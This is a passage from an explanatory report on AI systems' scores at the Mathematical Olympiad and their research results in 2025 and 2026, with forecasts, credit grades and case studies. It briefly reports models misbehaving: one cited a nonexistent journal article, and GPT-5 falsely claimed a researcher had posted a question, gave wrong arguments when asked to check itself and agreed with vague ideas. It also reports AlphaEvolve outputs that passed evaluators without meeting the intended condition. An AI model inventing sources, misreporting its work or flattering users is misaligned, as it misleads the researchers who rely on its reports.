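It uses five tiles, while the diagonal pattern needs six. On the full grid the minimum is 2,112. A contestant had to find that number and then prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. Almost nobody did both except the five contestants with full marks. The models did not even find the number, although an OpenAI researcher said that the company's model knew it didn't have the right answer.

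Epoch AI did consider the models' reliability a real achievement. Each model submitted a single answer per problem, and the five proofs had no logical gaps, though they were in a form that no computer could check. Public models were much less reliable. Epoch AI credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving problem 3 in the best of four attempts on MathArena, a site that tests models on contest problems. But in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University reports that the public models tested there produced no completely correct solution. The two accounts may differ because Epoch AI counted the best attempt rather than all of them.

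Epoch AI's interpretation looks right for what the paper could measure. The perfect scores of July 2026 did cover that year's hardest problems, but they came too late to predict anything about research, because OpenAI had already published an AI-generated disproof of a well-known conjecture in May.

### What medals predict for people

Agarwal and Gaule traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who took part in the olympiad between 1981 and 2000. About 22 per cent earned a doctorate in mathematics. One per cent later spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where an invitation is an honour, and 0.2 per cent, or about ten people, won a Fields Medal, the subject's best-known prize.

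Even among olympiad contestants from the same country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point went with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A pupil who scored seven points more, the difference between the AI scores of 2024 and 2025, would be seven percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate and would publish about a fifth more papers. Points on the harder problems predicted more than points on the easier ones, so missing the sixth problem in 2025 matters more than losing seven points on easier problems would.

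An olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. The comparison includes only 145 gold medallists with doctorates, so the factor of fifty is based on very few prizes, but later awards fit the pattern. According to IMO (2026), two of the four Fields medallists of 2026 had won olympiad gold: Yu Deng (2006) and Jacob Tsimerman (2003 and 2004).

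The prediction also takes a long time to come true. Deng and Tsimerman won their Fields Medals about twenty years after their olympiads. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard, a professor at Imperial College London, who said that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with a gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

Buzzard's objection is consistent with the career data, because a medal is good evidence that a teenager could do research after years of study but very poor evidence that they could do it now. People normally take years to get from a medal to research, so a similar wait for machines needs special explanation only if one expected them to skip that study.

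Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries later published 34 per cent less than those from rich countries and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly why, but the explanations they consider include weaker universities and better-paid work elsewhere.

### Why the link may not hold for machines

People's olympiad scores probably predict their success in research because both depend on traits the contest doesn't measure directly, such as an interest in mathematics and the ability to keep learning it. A machine can score well without them. Litt argued in January that researchers get to know a new mathematical object by playing with it over months, and that a model could do this only if its developer trained a new version. A 2025 language model left alone for ten years would not become a researcher, as a young medallist might.

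Preparation for the test can also weaken the link between a medal and later research. Agarwal and Gaule considered the possibility that contestants from some countries train harder for the olympiad and so have less mathematical ability than their scores imply. This concern may apply more strongly to AlphaProof, which trained on 80 million statements, far more than any pupil has.

Machines can also earn the same points by a different kind of work. The hardest problem of 2024 required a proof about a function with a certain property. People solve it by building up general facts about such functions. AlphaProof applied the given property over and over, in what Epoch AI describes as a long and tedious analysis of cases. The organizers' guide for markers contains seven solutions, none of them like AlphaProof's. The proof is correct and earned full marks, but those marks are not evidence of a talent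 for abstraction, as a pupil's would have been.

Machines may still do as well at research as their scores suggest, or better. They know far more mathematics than any contestant, and a research problem, unlike an olympiad problem, may depend on an obscure theorem. A human medallist's career is a poor guide to a system with such a different mix of strengths. There are also too few systems to compile separate statistics for machines. Agarwal and Gaule had thousands of people to compare, while Litt counted only three or four models good at mathematics at the start of 2026, and those tended to solve the same problems.

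### Forecasts of olympiad gold

In late 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a question about AI progress on which their predictions differed, and settled on the olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Christiano put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20 per cent, and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 per cent.

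To avoid arguments, he fixed in advance which problem would count as the hardest. It would normally be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Under this rule, the hardest problem in 2024 was problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve, rather than problem 6, which it solved. In 2025 it was the tiling problem. The event he had given a 4 per cent chance therefore never happened, though it came close in 2024.

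The event given an 8 per cent chance happened in July 2025, at least in substance. The bet was based on a challenge that also required the AI to be open-source before the contest, and neither gold-level model was. But Christiano wrote on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he wanted the question settled by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold.

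Christiano also said how much credit he thought the winner would deserve. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained log₂(16/8) = 1 bit when it happened. Had it not happened, Christiano would have gained log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit is a modest gain, and Christiano thought it reasonable for onlookers not to update much, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

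His discussion with commenters was more accurate than his numerical estimate. He said that with four contests to try, one would probably be quite easy for machines, and that this possibility accounted for most of the chance of gold. Epoch AI later found something close to this in the 2025 problems.

Some people inside the field were further off. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI recalled predicting in 2021, as a doctoral student, that AI would score 30 per cent on MATH, a standard set of contest questions, by July 2025. He thought everyone else's forecasts were too optimistic. In July 2025 he announced that OpenAI had achieved a gold-level score at the IMO.

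Forecasts made just before the event did better, though partly by luck. Epoch AI gave a language model only a 5 per cent chance of either producing a creative solution or solving problem 3 or 6. Two models then solved problem 3. This was technically a surprise, but problem 3 was easier than usual that year.

### Forecasts of research

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 when various tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task.

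The contest on the respondents' list was the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. In their combined forecast, AI's chance of winning it reached 50% before about 2035. Proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, came much later, on a chart that runs well past 2050. The respondents correctly expected contests to come first, but they overestimated the gap, since AI solved its first Millennium problem only 14 months after the gold-level scores.

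These dates were never very firm. On the separate question of when machines would beat people at every task, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that AI would not be writing papers of the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals, by early 2030. He staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, which implies a 25 per cent chance of losing. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the conditions. The papers had to be in number theory, the AI had to work without detailed mathematical guidance, each paper could use up to $100,000 of computing, and Litt would judge. The AI also had to be able to produce such papers repeatedly,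 so one odd counterexample to a big conjecture would not be enough.

In January 2026, half a year after the gold-level scores, Litt still put his chance of losing at about 25 per cent or a little higher. He thought the distance from an olympiad problem to good research was larger than some people believed. He expected that AI would not solve any Millennium problem by itself within ten years, and he put the chance of anyone at all settling the Riemann hypothesis in that time at 15 per cent.

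Within weeks, Litt had changed his mind. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him in February as saying, "I now expect to lose this bet." He conceded at the start of August, after OpenAI released ten new results, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, although no AI paper had yet met the bet's conditions. The closest candidate was the May disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) relays a report that Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals* without hesitation. But the disproof was a single counterexample, and the bet was about number theory.

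Litt's Millennium forecast held until September, or until November if only number theory counts. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that the night before the proof came out, someone at dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether it was still several years away. Because the mathematician Levent Alpöge directed the models in that case, one could argue that the AI did not work independently enough to contradict the exact wording of Litt's forecast. That argument would do little to rescue the forecast, since Litt had said in January that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably be so capable that the bet's requirement of repeated success no longer mattered.

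Litt's explanation of his mistake is more useful than the size of the mistake. He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and in August he still thought that AI's best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. He had also assumed that the models would need the skills a human researcher uses. Some were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models were so far beyond people in other respects.

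## Research results credited to AI in 2025

In 2025 AI earned credit in research mathematics for work ranging from finding a whole proof to finding a forgotten article. Three grades of credit make the cases easier to compare. An AI gets central credit if it found the main proof or the object that the result is about, step credit if it supplied one identifiable step in a proof that people otherwise built, and support credit if it searched the literature, checked arguments or wrote code. The grades describe who did what, not how important the result is, so an AI can get central credit for a minor theorem.

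### AlphaEvolve's constructions

In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which searches for mathematical objects whose quality a computer can score. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) recounts that its early successes included better ways of multiplying matrices of complex numbers and an improved lower bound on a kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball at once. An explicit arrangement of balls proves such a bound by itself, so AlphaEvolve gets the main credit.

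A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores results. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of these go into the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) usually had the model write programs that search for an object rather than output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to the language model can then start a search through millions of candidates with little compute. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language model, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind, needed millions.

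Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano, working with Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and published the failures along with the successes. It matched the best known result on most, beat it on several and fell short on others. One of the 67 was the tiling problem from the 2025 olympiad that both gold-level language models had failed to solve. AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement of tiles, which is half of a full solution.

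The most complete success concerned Kakeya sets. Take a cube of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around after p. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the question is how few points it can have. The best earlier construction used p³/4 + 7p²/8 points, plus an error term proportional to p. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with

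p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which is 53 out of 125 when p = 5. Deep Think then proved the formula and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. AI thus did nearly everything after people had chosen the problem, but the improvement affects only the smallest term. In four dimensions Deep Think's proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand. They also noticed that AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set was identical to a published one except in a small part of the space.

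People did more of the work on Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets. AlphaEvolve's construction in three dimensions was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and found a better one, which Tao planned to publish separately. This is step credit, since AlphaEvolve provided the starting point.

In the two-dimensional version, the goal is to find a set that leaves out as many of the q² points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The team then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, which is far more when q is large, and it soon found such sets. Olympiad contestants have a similar advantage, since they know that a short solution exists.

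Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it. Users also had to watch for objects that passed the evaluator's test without meeting the intended condition, which could happen, for example, if the evaluator tested the condition only at sample points. The team needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, and on one easy problem they beat the published bound with a few dollars' worth of language-model calls. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, instead describes experts spending many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. The greater experience of Georgiev's team may explain some of this difference.

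Georgiev and colleagues judged that AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to look for. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Hardness results in complexity theory

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to show that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. The best known of these is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. They proved that finding a tour within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. The previous record was 117/116, so the margin proved to be NP-hard rose from 0.86 to 0.91 per cent above the shortest tour. The result is another small step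 in a long series of improvements, which earlier went from 5381/5380 through 220/219 and 123/122.

Such hardness proofs rely on a gadget, a small network that translates one constraint from a problem known to be hard into the new problem. People first had to restructure the proof so that any gadget with certain checkable properties would give a hardness result. AlphaEvolve then found the gadgets and gets central credit for them.

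Nagda and colleagues also studied the problem of dividing a network's points into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. They showed that guaranteeing 98.7 per cent of the maximum is NP-hard. The earlier figure was 98.83 per cent. For three groups, AlphaEvolve's gadget gave a better result than all earlier gadgets, but did not beat the best result by another method.

The number of constraints to check in a gadget for these problems grows exponentially with the gadget's size. AlphaEvolve rewrote the checking program to run about 10,000 times faster, so it also gets support credit. The researchers inspected the fast checker and then verified the final gadgets with the slow one, so the theorems do not depend on the new code.

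Another result combined work by AlphaEvolve and people. It concerns random networks in which every point has four links, and the problem is to find the lowest upper limit that an efficient algorithm can certify on the share of links running between two groups, however the points are split. The answer was previously placed between 0.875 and 0.933. Networks found by AlphaEvolve raised the lower figure to 0.911, assuming an unproved conjecture, and human analysis reduced the upper one to 0.916. Nagda and colleagues could not reproduce the networks by prompting a language model directly. They also think that people or conventional software would have been unlikely to find them, though they include no outside expert's opinion on this.

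### Steps in human proofs

GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, was a general language model that mathematicians could question in ordinary prose. One of its first contributions to a research paper was a single function for *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen, 2025). The paper studies problems in which a quantum computer checks a proof that is itself a quantum state. The checker may err, and researchers want it to accept valid proofs with probability as close to 1 as possible. A method from earlier in 2025 had made the gap below 1 doubly exponentially small, roughly 1 divided by 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Scott Aaronson and Freek Witteveen proved that no method that treats the checker as a black box can do better.

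Their proof follows how the checker behaves as an angle θ changes. At each angle the checker has a list of acceptance probabilities λ₁, λ₂, …. The proof needs a single function of θ that shows when any of these is close to 1 and that cannot change too abruptly. GPT-5 suggested the sum of the terms 1/(1 − λᵢ), which becomes very large when any λᵢ approaches 1. After the paper appeared, Phillip Harris proposed the product of the terms 1 − λᵢ, which falls towards 0 when any λᵢ approaches 1 and is easier to analyse. Harris became a co-author. GPT-5 gets step credit for the sum, although the revised proof uses the product instead.

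The other clear example is in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection that OpenAI published in November. It concerns problem 848 on a website of Paul Erdős's questions. The problem is about sets of whole numbers between 1 and N in which ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for any two members a and b, which may be equal. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, which leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25, have this property and make up 4 per cent of all whole numbers. Erdős asked whether any other such set can contain more numbers when N is large.

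Wouter van Doorn had shown on the website that such a set contains at most about 10.5 per cent of the numbers. Mehtaab Sawhney then gave GPT-5 Pro, the version of GPT-5 that thinks longest, a prompt based on another user's comment. After 21 minutes it replied with a new idea. The expected members of the set are numbers with a remainder of 7 or 18, and a single unexpected member would severely restrict all the others. A set with such a member contains at most about 5.5 per cent of the numbers. GPT-5's attempts to go further were full of errors, but Sawhney and Mark Sellke completed the argument. If the unexpected member is even, for instance, the limit drops to 3.8 per cent, below the 4 per cent that Erdős's set achieves. Sawhney and Sellke describe GPT-5's contribution as a step between two stages of human mathematics.

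### Whole proofs

The first GPT-5 proof to attract wide attention was of a result that people had already surpassed. On 20 August, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted a proof about gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The proof concerned how large the steps can be while guaranteeing that no step lowers the function by more than the step before it. In the first version of a recent paper, human researchers had proved that this guarantee holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change, and that it can fail above 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro this version and asked it to improve the result. In under 18 minutes, it proved that the guarantee holds up to 1.5/L.

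GPT-5 gets central credit for this proof, which Bubeck checked. However, the second version of the human paper had already reached 1.75/L, the best possible value. Bubeck estimated that some experts could have found GPT-5's proof in hours and most in a few days. *Mathematical research with GPT-5* (Diez, da Maia and Nourdin, 2025) reports that Ernest Ryu, a specialist in the field at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated it would take an experienced researcher a few hours.

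Bubeck's post prompted those three probabilists to run an experiment with GPT-5 in their own area. A recent theorem stated that certain sums of random quantities approach the bell curve when their fourth moment, the average of the fourth power, approaches 3, but it did not give the speed. GPT-5 produced a bound on the speed using the right tools, but with an error that could have invalidated the proof. When the mathematicians asked it to check the formula, it gave another wrong argument for it, and it corrected the mistake only after they pointed to the exact equation. On a second version of the problem, GPT-5 missed a useful fact in a paper they had given it. When they asked whether the paper had anything of the kind, it answered no, and they had to tell it which equation to look at.

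GPT-5 wrote the first proof under close supervision, so it gets the main credit for that result. On the second problem, it shares credit with the people who supplied the missing fact. Diez and colleagues described GPT-5 as an "executor". They considered the results incremental and found that using it slowed them down because they had to verify everything.

Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, came closer to measuring a success rate. They chose five unsolved problems in combinatorial optimization, most of which they expected to be simple, and gave GPT-5 the papers the problems came from but not their own conjectures. It produced nearly correct solutions to three. For one of these, its answer differed from the researchers' conjecture, which they then found to be false. GPT-5 failed on a problem that required combining results from two papers. For the last and hardest problem, it proposed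 the algorithm the researchers had in mind, but GPT-5 could not analyse it. *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025) counts this as three problems solved, which slightly overstates the result, since a nearly correct proof still needs someone to repair it.

Ryu's October result is the most substantial of these proofs. It settled the 42-year-old question about Nesterov's method, a faster relative of gradient descent. Researchers knew that the method brings a function's value toward its minimum. But a function can have many lowest points, like a valley with a flat floor, and nobody knew whether the method converges to one of them or keeps drifting along the floor.

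Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, first replaced the separate steps with a smooth motion. Suppose that this motion keeps returning close to two lowest points, *a* and *b*, a distance *d* apart. For every lowest point there is a known "energy" that settles to a limit as time passes. Subtracting the energy for *b* from the energy for *a* cancels most of the terms. What remains shows that

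(distance to *a*)² − (distance to *b*)²

must also settle to a single value. Near *a* this expression is −d², and near *b* it is +d². The two can agree only if d = 0, so *a* and *b* are the same point.

GPT-5 Pro came up with the final argument and gets central credit. About 80 per cent of what it produced along the way was wrong. Jang and Ryu filtered out the errors, picked the promising ideas and decided when an approach was exhausted. Later, another researcher, James Lee, needed only a single prompt to get a correct proof on the third attempt. The prompt suggested considering pairs of possible end points, a hint that Jang and Ryu call mild, although the proof depends on comparing two such points. The choice to start with a smooth motion also mattered, because GPT-5 did not succeed when asked directly about the original method.

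The authors regard the proof as simple in hindsight, but Ryu and several other specialists had looked for one and missed the key subtraction. The proof is therefore the best evidence from 2025 that a language model could find something experts had overlooked. An earlier version of the paper also included partial results on a related problem, but the authors withdrew them after finding a fatal error in an AI-generated argument that they had not checked carefully.

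In November OpenAI's collection presented four new results in mathematics, including the solution of problem 848. GPT-5 had the least help with a question from 2012 about growing networks. New points join the network one at a time, and a hidden number *w* affects where they attach. The question is whether *w* can be recovered from a single snapshot of the network. GPT-5, running inside a program that managed its work, used the share of points with only one link. This share rises steadily from 2/3 when *w* is 1 to 3/4 as *w* grows without limit, so measuring it reveals *w*. Bubeck and colleagues credit GPT-5 with all the main ideas and say that people filled in some details, which makes this another case of central credit. All three people who wrote this part worked at OpenAI, and the paper contains no outside assessment of the result's importance.

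*Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025) describes a proof that several models found without human intervention. The integrals are numbers that geometers attach to families of curves, and each depends on a list of exponents with a fixed total. In the simplest case, with six exponents adding up to 3, the list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives the value 6, while 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 1. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zürich had wanted a toy problem to test an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The experiment suggested that the value is always largest when the exponents are as equal as possible.

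Colleagues confirmed that the question was open, and Schmitt submitted it to IMProofBench, a project that tests AI on research-level problems. Three OpenAI models found the same proof over multiple runs. The proof varies two exponents while keeping their sum fixed, and uses general inequalities to show that the value rises towards the middle and then falls. Moving one unit from a larger exponent to a smaller one therefore never lowers the value, and repeating this evens out the whole list. Other models handled only the simplest case or gave false counterexamples, and one cited a journal article that does not exist.

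AI receives central credit here in the fullest sense. But Schmitt says that the proof was unexpectedly simple and that the theorem is arguably borderline for publication. AI also provided support by formalizing the non-geometric part of the argument. Claude Code did this in about a day with advice from GPT-5.2, although Schmitt had never used Lean.

### The Erdős problems and the word "open"

Erdős posed questions throughout his more than 1,500 papers. Thomas Bloom's website collects these questions, and at the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 and marked 685 as open. That month OpenAI staff announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Mathematicians soon objected that the solutions were already in the literature. GPT-5 had found other people's proofs, which is support credit, but many readers had thought it produced new ones.

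The searches themselves were impressive. In their November collection, Bubeck and colleagues present the ten solutions as literature search and explain why people had missed them. The solution to problem 515 follows from a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the question and uses different vocabulary. The answer to problem 1043 is a side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier article in German. GPT-5 also found notable partial progress on ten other problems and a misprint in the statement of another.

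The episode showed how little the label "open" can mean. On Bloom's site it meant roughly that at least one professional had searched the internet for a solution and found none. Elsewhere it can mean that nobody had posed the problem before, as Diez and colleagues said of theirs and as was the case with Schmitt's. Specialists are known to have tried and failed to solve only some open problems, such as the one about Nesterov's method. An announcement that AI has solved an open problem is therefore hard to judge without knowing who had tried it before.

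Bloom, Tao and others responded by also posting failed searches on the site. If several language models can't find a solution in the literature, the literature probably doesn't contain one. These posts had made the label more informative by January 2026, when AI systems began to produce new solutions to problems on the list.

A model can also repeat a published proof without citing it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code that had interested them for years. GPT-5 gave several faulty arguments and falsely claimed that one of the researchers had already asked the question on a web forum, but it eventually gave an elegant and correct proof. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had seemed to deserve central credit for the result, but it was probably recalling Alon's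 proof. When GPT-5 Pro was asked in a new query, it even named Alon's paper.

### The pattern of the year

By December, AI had been credited with a central role in a fair number of results, but these were mostly small lemmas, extensions of recent theorems and slightly better constructions. OpenAI's own collection calls its new results "modest in scope but profound in implication". AI was most reliably helpful in searching the literature. Experts usually chose the problems and nearly always had to check the answers.

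Timothy Gowers, who contributed a chapter to that collection, had not yet seen a language model make a decisive contribution to his research. GPT-5 had found references for him, solved small subproblems in seconds and explained why some of his ideas could not work. When he offered vaguer ideas, it tended to agree with them and supply details that failed on inspection. He thought models were not yet likely to have the main idea for a difficult problem, meaning one that the standard tricks of its field cannot solve. Nesterov's problem comes closest to an exception, but its proof needed only a familiar energy function and a subtraction.

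These cases are also a selection. Schmitt lists six more 2025 papers that used language models, in areas from geometry to statistics, and mathematicians rarely write papers about failed attempts. The few available success rates are lower than the headlines suggest. Feldman and Karbasi got nearly correct solutions to three of five problems chosen to be easy. OpenAI's search covered every open problem on Bloom's site and found complete published solutions for fewer than 2 per cent of them.

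## Research results of 2026 and how long they took to follow the medals

In 2026, AI systems went from minor Erdős problems in January to the Riemann hypothesis in November. The table shows the time from 19 July 2025, when OpenAI announced its gold-level score, to the date each result became public, rounded to the nearest month.

| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Erdős problem 728 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 6 |
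| February | About half of the ten First Proof questions | Internal OpenAI model | 7 |
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | 10 |
| May | Nine of 353 open Erdős problems | Google DeepMind agent | 10 |
| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 12 |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | OpenAI's Astra | 12 |
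| September | Navier–Stokes problem | 10,000 OpenAI agents | 14 |
| 5 October | Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths | Internal Anthropic model | 15 |
| 6 October | Full or partial results on 372 problems | Internal OpenAI model | 15 |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Claude, guided by Levent Alpöge | 16 |
| 23–24 November | VP versus VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI | 16 |
| 24 November | Linear programming and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture | OpenAI | 16 |
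| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem | Internal Anthropic model | 16 |

The length of the delay depends on which result one counts. Ryu's proof about Nesterov's method came three months after the gold-level scores, but it mattered mainly to specialists in optimization. The unit distance result came after ten months. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Counting from the silver-level score of July 2024 adds a year to each figure.

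### Erdős problems from January

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of open Erdős problems to language models. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problems sound easier than they were.

On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333. Within hours another user of Thomas Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used Harmonic's system Aristotle to check the logic.

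Price asked a chatbot for a solution, gave the answer to a fresh copy to check, and repeated this until the argument looked workable. He judged that he could not verify the final proofs himself, so he and Barreto had to find mathematicians to do it. One of their more significant results, on problem 1196, became a paper in May with Terence Tao among the co-authors.

The companies worked through the list more systematically. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 of the site's open problems. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported results on the 353 open problems that had already been written in a formal language. Its best agent resolved nine by itself, at a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per problem tried, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

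Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the number of resolved problems on Bloom's site rose from 420 at the end of October 2025 to 565 at the start of September 2026. People, not AI, solved some of the additional 145. Others may already have had solutions when Bloom added them to the site, since he added 112 problems during that period.

Until May, most of the new AI solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised Bloom. He had expected more from the companies, whose internal models were stronger.

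### First Proof

An open Erdős problem may be hard or merely neglected, and its solution may already be in a model's training data. First Proof, a test held in February, avoided both difficulties. Eleven research mathematicians chose ten questions from their own work, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. They had already proved each answer in about five pages or less, but had not posted the proofs online. Many of the questions were too small to publish separately, so the test covered lemmas more than theorems. But the questions were not necessarily easy. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

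Public models offered answers to all ten questions, and two of the answers held up, according to The Sociable. OpenAI also tried all ten with an internal model. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of the model's proofs likely to be correct. It had been confident of another proof that turned out to be wrong.

The rules did not allow people to help the models, but The Stack reports that OpenAI's researchers prompted theirs and kept no clear record of their prompts. They later found a way to get similar results without intervening, but tried it on only one of the proofs. The score of five is therefore good evidence that a model could write short research proofs by February, but weaker evidence that it could do so without help.

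### The unit distance conjecture

The number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane depends on how the points are arranged. A square grid of 100 points with one-unit spacing has 180 such pairs, since most points have four neighbours at that distance. A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, a point in the middle of a large grid has twelve others exactly one unit away, four along the grid lines and eight in slanted directions that come from 3² + 4² = 5².

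Finer grids raise the count further, but only slowly. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. His conjecture was that, for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

OpenAI's model disproved this conjecture, which most mathematicians had believed. For some fixed ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of points that exceed the limit. The model's construction uses algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians confirmed it, presented a streamlined version and commented on its importance. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, called it "definitely an intimidating construction".

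Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which says that any large set of numbers must have either very many different sums of pairs or very many different products of pairs. They found a set of real numbers for which both counts are smaller than expected. So mathematicians could understand and build on this AI proof almost at once, which was not true of many AI proofs later in the year.

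### The Jacobian conjecture

A year to the day after OpenAI announced its gold-level score, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The polynomial map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The Jacobian conjecture stated that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Alpöge said Claude Fable 5 had discovered the counterexample, which is in three-dimensional space. Its determinant is 1 everywhere.

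Checking such an example involves calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. The counterexample had passed verification by the following morning, London time, according to Fortune (2026).

### The ten results of August

OpenAI's ten results of 1 August came from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. They ranged from how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions to quantum complexity theory, and in each case there had been no progress on the main result for at least ten years.

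One of them, Erdős problem 183, concerns how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when every pair of points is joined by a line in one of *k* colours. The number is six for two colours and seventeen for three. Astra proved that it grows faster than any exponential function of *k*. People prepared all ten manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean.

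In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026) took this as the cost per problem rather than for all ten, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems.

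On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2 per cent. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the rate was at most 1 to 5 per cent.

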